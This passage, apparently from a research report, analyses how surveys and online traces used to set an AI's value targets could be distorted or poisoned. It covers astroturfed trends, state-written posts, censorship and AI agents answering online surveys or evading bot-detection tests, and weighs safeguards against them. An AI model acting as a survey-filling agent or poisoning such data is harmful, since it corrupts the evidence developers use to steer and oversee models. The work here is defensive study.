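Someone who is afraid to criticise the government can also say "don't know". Truex and his student Xiaoxiao Shen built an index from such answers. They took the average rate of refusals and "don't knows" on three questions about the regime (confidence in the government, democracy and human rights) and subtracted the rate on three harmless questions (trust in other people, life satisfaction and confidence in television). If 9% don't answer the regime questions and 4% don't answer the others, the index is five points. The subtraction is meant to correct for people who often have no opinion.

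The World Values Survey data that Shen and Truex used include 59 samples from authoritarian countries. The index averaged 2.2 points in these samples and 1.4 in full democracies. In Singapore, Thailand and Zimbabwe, among others, it was no higher than is normal in a democracy. Shen and Truex reason that more people would avoid these questions if they were afraid, so they doubt that falsification is widespread in most authoritarian countries. The harshest governments, such as North Korea's, don't allow the survey.

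China was an exception, with some of the highest scores in the 2001, 2007 and 2012 surveys. Truex estimates that roughly 10% of Chinese citizens don't feel comfortable revealing their attitudes about the regime. China's scores may be high because it has no competitive election for its leader. Authoritarian countries that hold such elections tended to have lower scores, perhaps because people there are more used to hearing and voicing opposition.

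A low refusal rate is weak evidence that people answered honestly. Where everyone knows the approved answer, refusing to answer may look disloyal, so a frightened person might find it safer to praise the government. In China, refusals are most common among older, less educated and rural people, but Robinson and Tannenberg found that wealthy, urban and younger respondents overstated their support most. The people who refuse and the people who pretend may be largely different groups, so a developer can't use the number of refusals to estimate the number of false answers.

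Some experiments have looked for fear more directly. The anthropologist Jason Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, cites one in which researchers told some respondents that the Communist Party was sponsoring the survey. These people didn't refuse more questions or report more trust than others. This suggests little fear, unless people assumed that the Party could see any survey. Hickel also cites a test that measured implicit trust by how quickly people associated the government with positive words, and found it similar to the trust they stated. Carter and colleagues reply that people who worry about online surveillance may control their answers on a computer, and that fear can become a habit that produces quick, approving responses.

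Some people overstate their support for reasons other than fear. Nicholson and Huang measured how much respondents adjust their behaviour to impress others. Those at the top of this scale overstated their trust in the central government more than those at the bottom, which suggests that some people see expressing such trust as good manners.

### Does the bias reach religion and morality?

Most questions in a values survey aren't about the government. Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with list experiments on several subjects. With the corrections in *Errata*, people overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by an average of 14.2 points across 21 studies. The average differences were between one and two points for attitudes to gays and lesbians, and about one point for religious prejudice. None of these smaller differences was statistically significant.

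These results are reassuring, but they measure whether people hide prejudice, and a developer would also need to know whether people hide a loss of faith. In a country that punishes people for leaving the majority religion, someone asked how important God is to them could meet all four conditions for a false answer. Where officials distrust churches, a believer might have reason to understate their faith. Moral questions can also become political. If a government promoted traditional families, people might treat a question about working mothers as a test of loyalty.

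A developer therefore can't assume that a question is safe just because it was safe in another country. The evidence justifies more concern about questions on governments and leaders, but it doesn't show that answers about religion are honest everywhere.

### Correcting a target

The simplest correction, subtracting the average bias, gives only a rough estimate of real support. If 90% of people say they support an authoritarian government, subtracting 14 points gives 76%. But Blair and colleagues' corrected estimates imply only a 50% chance that the bias in a new study lies between 4.5 and 23.9 points. That gives a 50% chance that real support is between about 66% and 86%, even if the list experiments behind these numbers had no deflation.

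Subtracting the same amount from every group's reported support could also leave the groups in the wrong order. When Carter and colleagues asked directly, members of China's ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi. In the list experiments, support was about 20 points higher among the Han. This reversal is uncertain, because Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment with 2,000 people can't reliably detect a gap of less than about 20 points between groups.

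A better correction would require a separate list experiment for each sensitive question in each country, repeated in every survey wave, along with a placebo list. With 1,200 respondents, each estimate would have a margin of error of about ten points. Researchers could halve the variance by giving everyone two lists and adding the sensitive statement to only one, chosen at random. But the experiments would still need funding, and in China an authority would have to approve the lists.

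Even a perfect list experiment would give only the share of people who hold an opinion. It wouldn't identify who lied, so a developer couldn't use it to correct individual answers like the ones Zhang, Xu and Zhang used for fine-tuning. It also wouldn't show how strongly people hold their real views.

Robinson and Tannenberg warn that comparisons between countries may be biased if people falsify their answers more under some governments than others, so leaving the answers uncorrected also has risks. But a developer that corrects answers only from countries it considers authoritarian has to decide which countries those are, and a mistaken correction would misrepresent people who answered honestly.

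### False answers and sincere beliefs

Propaganda creates a different problem. Suppose two people both say that China has the best system of government. One privately disagrees but is afraid to say so, while the other believes it, having learned it at school and rarely met anyone who disputes it. A good list experiment would remove the first person's support from the estimate but not the second's, because the second person's support is sincere.

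Carter and colleagues found that college-educated respondents supported the Party more than people with little schooling, even in the list experiments. They suggest that political education may have persuaded these graduates, or that graduates may support a system that has given them good jobs. In either case, a survey that records their support is accurate.

Respondents influenced by propaganda of this kind answer truthfully, so the propaganda isn't strategic manipulation of the survey. Fear does produce false answers, but this counts as manipulation only if a government intimidates people in order to influence decisions based on the survey. There is no evidence that any government has done this to change an AI.

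Better surveys can't settle whether a developer should copy beliefs that people formed under censorship, because that is a moral question. Everyone learns values from parents, schools and the media, and a developer who discounted some people's sincere beliefs would be deciding whose judgment counts. But copying them all would let a government influence a chatbot by controlling what its citizens can read.

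## Can the online traces used to estimate current values be poisoned?

A developer who doubts what people tell interviewers, or can't wait years for the next round of interviews, could instead look at what people do online. Searches, posts and likes leave records called *digital traces*, and new ones arrive every day.

Asking a language model what a country believes today doesn't avoid the delay between surveys. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four recent models' descriptions of 40 countries with survey results going back to about 1999. The models generally placed a country close to its latest surveyed position but tended to lag several years behind it. They also rarely reproduced a reversal in a country's values.

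### How a nowcast works

Nowcasting starts with past survey waves. For each country and wave, an analyst measures some online trace from the same period, such as the share of posts about religion that endorse a particular view. The analyst then looks for a formula that turns the trace into the survey result. The simplest is a straight line,

*V* = *a* + *bx*,

where *x* is the share of posts endorsing the view and *V* is the average survey answer on a scale from 1 to 10. The analyst chooses *a* and *b* to match the past results as closely as possible, then puts in today's *x* to estimate today's *V*.

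Suppose *a* is 2 and *b* is 5. If 400 of 1,000 current posts endorse the view, the estimate is 4.0. Someone who adds 72 endorsing posts raises the share to 472 out of 1,072, or 44%, and the estimate to 4.2. Nothing corrects the error until the next survey, which could be years away.

In general, false endorsing posts move the estimate by

*be*(1 − *x*),

where *e* is the contamination rate, in this case 6.7%. The same number of false answers would do more damage in a survey. If 1,000 genuine answers averaged 4.0, adding 72 false tens would raise the average by 0.4. But a manipulator has to get false answers into a survey's sample, while almost anyone can publish a post.

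Posts are also a much weaker basis for an estimate when they vary less than opinion does. Suppose 5% of 1,000 posts endorse a view, and in past data each two-percentage-point rise in that share went with a one-point rise in the survey average. Adding five endorsing posts would then raise the estimate by more than 0.2 points, and adding 72 would raise it by 3.2.

### Attempts to measure culture from traces

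Facebook sorts its users by interest so that companies can target advertisements, and it tells advertisers how many users in a given place share each interest. Obradovich, Özak and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding the measurement of culture with a sample of two billion humans*, collected these figures for nearly 60,000 interests in 225 countries and territories. They calculated the share of users in each country who had each interest, then measured how much the countries differed in these shares.

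Among the 69 countries with all the necessary data, these distances had a correlation of 0.54 with distances based on the World Values Survey, so one measure accounts for about 29% (0.54 squared) of the variation in the other. A program trained to predict close to 50 cultural traits, including generosity and gender bias, made predictions that had an average correlation of 0.6 with the observed traits.

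Facebook interests therefore contain real information about culture, but not enough to replace a survey. Obradovich and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that time spent on religious websites doesn't show how important religion is to someone. Their tests compared countries with one another, not with their own past, so a formula that distinguishes Germany from India might still miss a change in German values over five years.

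The company that owns the data also affects the result. Facebook decides which interests to list, and leaves out topics it bans, such as hate speech. *Studying Migrant Assimilation Through Facebook Interests* (2018) notes that Facebook's methods for inferring users' interests are not well documented. If measured interest in religion rose, an outsider could have trouble telling whether users or the methods had changed.

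More recent projects use language models to classify what people write online. *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (2025) describes models that classified 2.6 billion tweets from known locations in the United States. This produced 48 indicators, by month and by county, of subjects such as attitudes to migration. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) compares survey measures with an international version of the index, which covers about 10 billion tweets from 61 countries and includes indicators of religious expression. Both datasets end in 2023, so a developer would need newer posts to estimate current values.

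In *PoSSUM*, Cerina (2025) used a language model to build synthetic respondents from the posts and images of real users of X, formerly Twitter. A statistical correction made the sample more representative of American voters. In October 2024, a poll based on 1,054 users correctly predicted the presidential winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, DC). This is a good result, though most states are easy to predict.

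### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, the best-known failure of nowcasting, used Google searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) measured that share every week, and Google Flu Trends was meant to predict its figures, which usually came out about two weeks late.

In February 2013, news outlets reported that Google's search-based flu estimate was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues, found that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. A simple projection from the CDC's older figures had an average error about a third smaller than Google's. Combining the two sources cut Google's error by about half, so the searches did contain useful information.

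Part of the trouble came from the way Google built the first version. Its engineers searched 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms will match by chance, or because they follow the seasons as flu does. Searches about high school basketball, a winter sport, matched well enough that the engineers had to remove them. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual season.

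An analyst building a nowcast of values would have even less data to train it on. The 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues studied provide only 134 combinations of country and survey wave. If the analyst tested 60,000 Facebook interests unrelated to a particular value, about 60 would still appear related to it at a significance level of one in a thousand.

Lazer and colleagues distinguish two ways online data can change while analysts are relying on it. "Blue team" problems arise when the platform changes its own service. "Red team" attacks occur when the people being observed manipulate the data for their own ends, as when political campaigns try to make a candidate trend on Twitter.

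The flu case illustrates the first problem. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have increased flu-related searches even if flu itself had not increased. Lazer and colleagues consider such changes a more likely cause of the errors than alarming news stories, which can't explain two years of them. They couldn't prove this because Google never published its list of search terms. They found no sign that anyone had manipulated the searches.

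The flu case therefore shows how badly a nowcast can go wrong even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. *Twitter*, the same team's later reply to other researchers, stressed that not all projects of this kind have these problems. But anyone could compare the flu estimates with the official figures a few weeks later, a check that an estimate of values would lack.

### Fabricated trends in Turkey

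*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes how attackers pushed chosen phrases onto Twitter's list of trending topics in Turkey. An attacker used many accounts to post the phrase at almost the same moment, then deleted the posts, usually within ten minutes. This worked because Twitter's software counted posts without checking whether they still existed. To confirm how the attackers got their accounts, the researchers signed up an account of their own for a free-follower scheme. Over six months, the account posted and deleted 563 tweets that the researchers hadn't written.

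They then searched a 1% sample of all tweets for the same pattern. Between June 2015 and September 2019, they found 19,485 fabricated trends and 108,682 accounts that had taken part. In the summer of 2019, fabricated trends made up an average of 47.5% of the phrases that reached Turkey's top five each day, and 26.7% of those that reached the top ten.

Most customers wanted to draw attention to something specific. Of the 6,566 fabricated phrases from 2019, about a third advertised betting sites and other businesses. Another 1,219 were requests to the government, such as for jobs for food engineers, and 802 were political. Religious cults were behind 592 more, and some used them to spread false claims about evolution and gay people. The same groups of accounts often promoted rival parties, which suggests that the attackers sold their services to anyone who paid. A movement that wanted to influence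 a nowcast could presumably have hired them too, but nothing indicates that any did.

How much these attacks would have distorted a nowcast depends on what it counted. A nowcast based on trending topics would have been nearly useless in Turkey. One that had a language model read each post would have been distorted less, because the fake posts were strings of random words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". Fake posts might be harder to spot today, because current language models can write sensible short posts about a new phrase, which Elmas and colleagues thought software couldn't yet do.

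The false locations are a more specific concern for projects that rely on tweets with known locations, as the flourishing index does. Attacked trends accounted for 25% of the tweets about trending phrases, but 78% of those with a location tag. Many of these tags were false. The researchers followed a group of the accounts for a week and found that, judging by their tags, the average account had travelled more than 24,000 kilometres.

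Checking each account's history wouldn't have been a reliable defence either. In a sample of 1,031 accounts, 486 appeared to belong to real people having normal conversations, and the researchers suspect that attackers had hijacked most or all of them. The 13 owners they interviewed either didn't know about the hijacking or felt unable to do much about it. According to *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023), attackers used the same accounts for many trends.

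A fabricated trend can also change what real people write. In September 2018, attackers pushed a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" onto Turkey's trending list. The public then noticed it, and much of the reaction to it was negative. By the time anyone collected the tweets, the original fake posts were gone and the genuine reactions remained. Several academic studies treated the hashtag as a spontaneous expression of public feeling. A developer who counted the posts might have concluded that hostility to refugees had surged, even though many people used the hashtag to object to it.

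### State-written posts and deleted posts

A government can buy posts or have its own employees write them. In 2014 an anonymous blogger released emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a Chinese district of about 470,000 people. In those emails, King, Pan and Roberts (*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, 2017) found 43,757 posts written for the office by people posing as ordinary citizens. Nearly all came from government employees, and the researchers found no sign of bots, so software that detects automated accounts would probably have missed them.

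King and colleagues extrapolate from the district to estimate that the Chinese government produced about 448 million such posts in 2013, 212 million of them on commercial websites. They assume that officials elsewhere wrote about as many posts per internet user as those in Zhanggong, so the true number could be very different. They put the state's share of posts on commercial sites at one in 178, but this seems to include the posts on government sites. Dividing the 212 million by the 80 billion posts on commercial sites gives about one in 380.

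If these posts were spread evenly over all subjects, a contamination rate of one in 380 would move the estimate in the earlier example by less than 0.01. But they came in bursts and covered few subjects. Almost none argued with the government's critics. Most of the leaked ones praised China, the Communist Party's history or national heroes, and more than 18,000, posted around a single festival, were about veterans and martyrs.

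One of the questions Daryani and colleagues used to place countries on their map of values is about national pride, so a developer might count patriotic posts. Suppose 1% of genuine posts and half of the state's posts are about patriotism. The state would then have written about 12% of the posts on that subject. If 40% of the genuine posts on patriotism endorse the patriotic view, the estimate would rise by 0.35 under the same formula.

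King and colleagues infer that the government wanted to distract people from protests and other events that might bring crowds onto the streets. The posts show what a state can produce, but they are not evidence of an attempt to influence an AI.

Governments can also remove traces by deleting opposing posts, which raises the share of endorsing posts without anyone writing a new one. The table shows this effect for the original 1,000 posts, of which 400 endorse the view and 600 oppose it.

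| Change to the posts | Share endorsing | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4.0 |
| Add 72 endorsing posts | 44% | 4.2 |
| Delete 91 opposing posts | 44% | 4.2 |
| Do both | 48% | 4.4 |

Deletion is hard to spot because analysts cannot examine missing posts as they can suspicious ones. Its effect also varies by subject. According to King and colleagues, Chinese censors tolerate much criticism of officials and policies but stop discussions that could lead to collective action. A nowcast might therefore represent complaints about corruption fairly but greatly understate willingness to protest.

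Steady censorship would do less harm than a change in censorship between the last survey and the nowcast, because the analyst fits the formula to posts that have already been censored. If a government begins deleting twice as many critical posts, a developer will see what looks like growing support. Frightened users might make this worse by deleting their own critical posts or no longer writing them, much as frightened respondents hide their views from an interviewer.

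### When chatbots write the posts

Online traces can also misrepresent current values without manipulation if people let chatbots write their posts. Someone who asks for help with a comment about marriage may get text that reflects the model's estimate of public opinion in their country. If that estimate is several years out of date, as Daryani and colleagues' results suggest, the post will make current opinion look closer to past opinion than it is.

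Suppose the share of people who endorse a view falls from 40% to 30%, but chatbots write a quarter of the posts and still endorse it 40% of the time. The share of all posts endorsing the view is then 32.5%, so the nowcast shows only three-quarters of the change. A developer who used this result to update a chatbot would pass some of the old opinion on to the new model, which would then write some of the next year's posts.

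This effect is possible but hasn't been measured. Daryani and colleagues asked models to estimate how a population would answer survey questions, and didn't study posts. Many people probably tell a chatbot what they want to say, so the model supplies only the wording. The drift would be largest where people leave the opinion to the model as well.

### Errors inherited from the survey

Even clean traces can't correct a nowcast that an analyst has fitted to a false survey result. Suppose the analyst has results from two countries. In one, 20% of posts endorse a view and the average survey answer is 3. In the other, the figures are 60% and 5. These results give the formula in the earlier example, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 5.

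Now suppose a campaign in the second country raised its survey average from 5 to 6. The analyst would get 1.5 for *a* and 7.5 for *b*. For a third country, where 40% of posts endorse the view, the estimate would be 4.5 instead of 4.0, although nobody there had tampered with anything. Adding 72 false posts to 1,000 would also raise the estimate by 0.3 points instead of 0.2. Testing the formula against the two surveys used to fit it wouldn't reveal the problem, because it matches both exactly.

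Missing questions cause a similar difficulty. Daryani and colleagues found that gaps in the survey data were concentrated on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. To estimate those answers from online traces, an analyst would have to use a formula from countries where researchers could ask the question. People in those countries may also write more freely online, so the same share of critical posts could reflect different levels of discontent.

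Some researchers don't use posts. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) trains language models to predict the Chinese and American answers in wave 7 of the World Values Survey from the answers in wave 6, earlier trends and major events. Flooding a social network with posts would not directly affect such a forecast. But the forecast relies even more heavily on past surveys. If fear had made Chinese respondents overstate their trust in the government in one wave, the model would start from that exaggerated figure when predicting the next.

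## Which safeguards work against which kind of manipulation?

A developer can defend a value target while researchers collect the data and again before the results change the AI. No single safeguard stops all four routes of manipulation, and some obstruct one route but make another easier. Nobody has tested these safeguards on a survey that steers an AI, so the evidence comes from ordinary polls, experiments and theory.

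### Sampling from address lists

Researchers who sample from an address list pick homes at random, choose one adult in each, and send an interviewer or a letter with a single-use code. Someone organising a manipulation campaign therefore can't sign up to take part. To buy 60 of 1,200 answers in a country of 40 million adults, they would first have to find people who had been invited, and advertising for them would probably alert the researchers.

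Westwood thinks such surveys are probably immune to synthetic respondents because they are hard to get into, but this judgement is not based on a test.

The main drawbacks are the time and money that researchers spend on letters, reminders and visits, and they need more of these as response rates fall. Andrew Gordon of the panel company Prolific argues that in-person samples are typically less diverse than online ones, according to Retraction Watch. This may be true of volunteers at a university, but a national random sample with a good response rate should avoid the problem.

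Random selection can't stop a fieldwork company from inventing interviews or a government from removing questions, and it doesn't make frightened people honest. If people answer online, someone who was invited can also let an AI agent fill in the questionnaire, but that person is still one randomly chosen respondent with no more influence than any other.

### Checking identities and devices

*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* observes that most research platforms require little proof that a respondent is human. Some do much more. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) describes the checks on its American panel. Members need a mobile number from a paid US carrier. The company compares their details with public records such as the voter file, checks their location, looks for contradictions between surveys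 taken months apart, and limits how many surveys each person can take.

These checks make fake accounts more expensive, and random invitations within a panel make a manipulator need more of them. Suppose a panel has 50,000 genuine members and invites people at random to a survey of about 1,260. A manipulator would need about 2,500 accounts to supply 60 of the answers. Far fewer accounts are needed for groups that are hard to recruit. If the panel has only 500 genuine members of some minority and the survey needs 112 of them, 60 accounts posing as members of that minority would supply about 12 of the answers.

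Verasight's account is marketing, and the independent audit by Zhang and colleagues is less favorable. Verasight's respondents failed the audit's tests at one of the lower rates, but still more often than people supervised in person. Some respondents had therefore apparently passed the company's checks and then used AI, unless the tests misjudged them.

Identity checks can confirm that a participant is a real person, but not that the person writes the answers. *Who Answered This Survey?* gives the example of a store manager in Miami who starts a survey himself, reaches an open-ended question and tells his browser's AI agent to finish. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* notes that Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants", but many participants in the paper's pilot study tried to copy or paste text despite such checks. Shorter surveys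 would give people less reason to delegate. The World Values Survey, for example, is long enough that people would be tempted to hand it to an agent if they took it online. But a shorter survey wouldn't discourage someone who uses an agent to push a particular answer.

Identity checks don't stop organised campaigns either, because the members of a movement are real people with their own phones. They also reduce respondents' privacy, which Westwood considers a serious drawback on sensitive topics. Under an authoritarian government, they might also make genuine respondents less honest, because a person who has just given a survey company their identity document has more reason to think that officials could trace their answers.

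### Are panel checks enough?

Gordon's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* argues that good platforms can contain the threat from AI agents. He considers questions inside a survey only the minimum defence. Platforms can also examine a respondent's browser, network connection and how they physically use their device, which he says separates automated activity from people with close to 100% accuracy. He cites Prolific's test of its own tool and another in which CloudResearch detected every agent and correctly identified more than 99% of people. He invited Westwood to run his agent against Prolific's checks.

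Westwood would prefer that researchers rely less on cheap online samples, but he does not call for abandoning online research. He wants panel companies to disclose how often they re-verify members, how many surveys each member takes, how members have performed on past checks, and whether members hide their location. He would treat a company that refuses as high-risk. He suggests address-based sampling or closely vetted panels for research that needs high assurance, and more face-to-face interviews across the field.

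The two sides therefore agree that a managed panel is safer than an open marketplace. They disagree about whether its checks are good enough, and most of those who consider them adequate have ties to the industry. The letter by Rothschild and colleagues has two authors with ties to Prolific, and Verasight sells access to its own panel. Westwood's professional reputation is tied to the warning.

*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* says that nobody has independently validated platforms' countermeasures against determined attackers. Zhang and colleagues have since filled part of this gap. They report that the platforms with low failure rates use enrolment procedures that "seem to preclude launching many agents at scale". This supports Gordon. But Zhang and colleagues gave their agents the survey directly, without making them obtain accounts, so how many accounts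 a well-funded attacker could get remains unknown.

Gordon adds that a fraudster who gets caught loses the account and its earnings. That loss, like the cost of running an agent, would matter less to someone who wants to change an AI.

For ordinary research, where most cheaters are after the fee, a well-screened panel may well be good enough. A developer whose chatbot serves millions of people has better reason to follow Westwood and recruit from address lists, because that protection doesn't depend on detection keeping up with AI. Gordon himself told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting what online sampling will be like even a couple of months ahead.

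### Rotating and unpublished questions

An organiser who has the questionnaire can tell members exactly what to say. To prevent this, researchers could write a large bank of questions on each topic and draw a few at random for each survey wave. If a movement coaches its members on 10 questions from a bank of 50, and the survey uses 10 at random, on average two of the coached questions will appear. The campaign would then shift the topic's overall score about a fifth as much as it would with a known questionnaire.

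Keeping survey questions secret works better against scripted answers than against a general instruction, because members of a group told to answer as devout believers can do so on questions they have never seen. The questions also stop being secret once fieldwork starts, since any respondent can post them online.

Keeping the tests for AI secret has more support, because the only purpose-built agent that got past Zhang and colleagues' tests was the one whose designer knew them. The team therefore recommends that researchers vary their tests. Harder tests aren't necessarily better. More than 16% of the people the team supervised in person failed some of the tests it tried, and Westwood warns that difficult tasks can exclude less educated people and those answering in a second language. Removing these people would bias the results of a values survey.

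Rotating questions makes it harder to measure change. If agreement falls by four points between waves, new wording could be the reason. Researchers can keep some questions fixed to track change and rotate the rest. They can also compare the two sets. If answers to the published questions on religion move by ten points and answers to the unpublished ones by two, someone may have coached respondents on the published set.

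Keeping questions unpublished does not protect a survey from a government that requires approval of questionnaires, as China's does, because its officials would see the rotating questions in advance.

### Paying people to tell the truth

Researchers can't check whether someone has reported a value honestly, but they can pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's. The simplest scheme rewards matching answers, so people can earn more by writing what they expect others to write than by answering honestly. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but writes "lynx" because they expect others to write only that. In a values survey, an atheist in a religious country would earn more by claiming to believe.

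The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this by rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that 50% of people give. It earns a high score if respondents predicted 25% on average, because it is more common than they expected, and a low score if they predicted 75%.

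Let *f*ₖ be the share of people who give answer *k*, *g*ₖ the average prediction for it (a geometric mean), and *y*ₖ one respondent's own prediction. Someone who gives answer *k* receives

ln(*f*ₖ/*g*ₖ) + *α* Σⱼ *f*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ/*f*ⱼ).

The first part rewards surprisingly common answers. The second rewards accurate predictions, summed over all possible answers *j* and weighted by *α*. The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who holds a view tends to think it is more common than others think it is, and so expects it to be surprisingly common.

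Suppose everyone initially thinks the share of people who agree with a statement is equally likely to be 70% or 30%. A person who agrees treats their own view as evidence, puts a 70% chance on the higher figure, and predicts that 58% agree, while a person who disagrees predicts 42%. If the true share is 70%, the average prediction for "agree" is about 53%, so that answer scores ln(0.70/0.53), or 0.28, and "disagree" scores −0.43. If the true share is 30%, the scores are reversed.

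The person who agrees can therefore expect 0.7 × 0.28 − 0.3 × 0.43 = 0.07 points for an honest answer and −0.22 for a false one. Their score for the prediction is the same either way, so lying lowers their expected score by 0.29 points.

This holds only if the others also answer honestly and the sample is large. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the scheme to training language models, notes that it can fail in a group of three. The paper also notes that the incentive shrinks towards zero when people already know how common each answer is, which matters more for values surveys. If everyone knows from a previous wave that 70% agree, they will all predict 70%. If 70% still agree, both answers score zero and lying carries no penalty. The World Values Survey publishes its results, so the scheme would tend to work worst on questions whose answers rarely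 change.

There isn't much evidence that the method works in practice. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review of research on what people say they would choose or pay for, describes one comparison in which the method removed the bias for only one of the goods tested, and cites another study in which it did better than asking people to swear an oath. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 payment schemes and concluded that the evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend their use yet. Most of them are so complicated that respondents can't see how their answers affect their pay, so the incentive may have no effect.

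### When respondents care about the AI

These schemes assume that respondents care only about the payment, but Lehmann notes that people with a stake in the decision behave very differently. In the example above, if researchers pay a dollar per point, a respondent who lies loses 29 cents. A movement could reimburse 60 members who lied for a total of about $17.

Raising the stakes to $100 per point would bring that to about $1,720. With *α* set to 1, the bonuses and penalties add up to zero. But if the true share were 70%, honest people who disagree would lose about $59 each. To avoid charging them, researchers would have to pay everyone at least that much, or about $71,000 for 1,200 respondents, which is much more than it would cost to buy the lies.

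Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that this problem persists even when someone can check the answers later. In their example, a city asks experts how likely a flood is before deciding how much to spend on barriers. Some of the experts own property that the barriers would affect. If the city spends *ℓ* times the average reported probability, then in the worst case the decision will be wrong by at least roughly

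(*γ*/*β*) × (*ℓ*²/*n*),

where *γ* is the experts' total outside interest in the decision, *β* is the budget for paying them, and *n* is their number. A larger budget reduces the error, but no finite budget eliminates it unless the city ignores the experts. Values surveys are harder still, since no later event reveals whether an answer was true. Wüthrich and colleagues know of no scheme for such unverifiable answers that deals with outside interests.

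The result for bribes is more encouraging. If experts don't care about the decision and someone is paying them to lie, a survey with a large enough budget for payments can make bribery unprofitable. In principle, payments could therefore deter a company that buys answers, but they could never guarantee honesty from believers who want a more religious chatbot. A bonus also does little to get honest answers from people who fear the police.

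The *ℓ*² in the formula is also a reason to make a target less sensitive to the survey. Halving *ℓ* halves the benefit of each lie, so people lie less, and halves the effect of the lies they do tell, so the possible error falls to a quarter. But the formula applies to a single decision. A movement that expects a false answer to keep affecting the AI through many updates has more to gain than the formula implies.

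### Comparing a result with another survey

Before accepting an update, a developer can check whether an independent survey found the same thing. If the two surveys' averages are *S* and *R*, with standard errors *s* and *r*, the developer might accept the update only if

|*S* − *R*| ≤ 2√(*s*² + *r*²).

In the earlier survey, 60 false tens among 1,200 genuine answers raised the average by 0.29. Comparing that survey with a clean one of the same size would reveal the difference a little over 60% of the time. With a clean survey of 4,800 people, the detection rate would be about 82%. With only 30 false answers and the same-size survey, it would be about 20%. The rule would also raise false alarms on about five of every 100 questions when neither survey contained false answers.

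The second survey has to recruit people differently. Westwood simulated an attack on five of ten election polls, adding fewer than 30 false responses to each targeted sample of 1,500. This made a narrow lead in the combined polls look like a tie, while every poll remained within a plausible range of sampling error.

A developer who has a large, recent random sample might as well use it as the target. Comparing other data with a random sample is most useful when the sample is smaller or covers only some of the questions. Developers can also check nowcasts this way, confirming or correcting the estimates when survey results arrive. Two surveys could agree and both be wrong in a country where the same officials approve every questionnaire and the same fears affect every respondent.

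### Limiting how far a target can move

Closing only part of the gap at each update slows a campaign down, but a bigger campaign still has a bigger effect. A fixed cap prevents this. If *c* is the most that a target may move, then

*T*ₙ = *T*ₙ₋₁ + the change the survey suggests, up to *c* in either direction.

If each update can move the target by at most 0.1 on the ten-point scale, a campaign that shifts the survey by three points moves the target no further than one that shifts it by 0.1. The cap doesn't reduce the effect of the smaller campaign, however, and either campaign can try again at the next wave. If every survey is half a point too high, the target will be wrong by half a point after five updates. A real change of half a point would also take five updates to reach the target, or 25 years if waves come every five years.

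A developer could also limit how far a value can move in total from the last one that a random-sample survey confirmed. Repeated small campaigns could then not push the value past that limit until researchers ran another such survey.

Some limits on a target should stay fixed whatever a survey finds, because they hold even against a government that controls the whole survey. For example, a developer might decide to keep the target for a question between 3 and 5. If someone added 1,200 fake answers of 10 to 1,200 genuine answers averaging 4, the survey average would rise to 7, but the target would stop at 5.

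The developer can also restrict what a survey may influence. For example, survey results could determine how a chatbot describes Jordanian opinion about women in politics, but not whether it gives a Jordanian woman worse career advice than a man. OpenAI relied on reviewers who could refuse the public's proposals case by case, but written limits would be easier to inspect.

Fixed limits reduce the worst possible damage from every kind of manipulation, and they work without detecting it. They don't prevent manipulation within the permitted range. They also give considerable power to whoever sets them, because the limits overrule honest results outside the range too. Governments and movements would then have reason to lobby the developer instead of manipulating the survey.

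### Undoing a bad update

A developer can reverse an update after discovering a problem if it has kept a dated copy of every target, the survey data and calculation method behind it, and a list of the models that used that target. With detailed records, the developer can also keep the honest updates that came later.

Suppose a target starts at 4.0 and each survey moves it 30% of the way toward that survey's result. The first result is a false 4.5, and the next two are a correct 4.2, so the target ends up at 4.18. If the developer then learns that the first result was false and restores the original target of 4.0, the real change measured by the later surveys is lost too. With complete records, the developer can instead recalculate the target without the first survey and get 4.10.

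Storing the files costs little, but retraining a model costs more. Nobody can take back the answers the model has already given, and some of them will have become posts that feed the next nowcast. Detailed survey records could also expose respondents if stored carelessly. A developer can only undo manipulation that someone discovers, and if a state has never allowed an honest survey, there may be no clean version to restore.

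### Faster updates or better checks?

A time-indexed target is meant to keep up with people's values, but checking survey results takes time. The Bible Society withdrew *The Quiet Revival* after 50 weeks. Suppose a similar problem goes undiscovered for that long and makes every result half a point too high, and the developer closes 30% of the gap at each update. A target that updates once in that time will be wrong by 0.15 points, while one that updates monthly will have absorbed about 11 false results and be wrong by 0.49.

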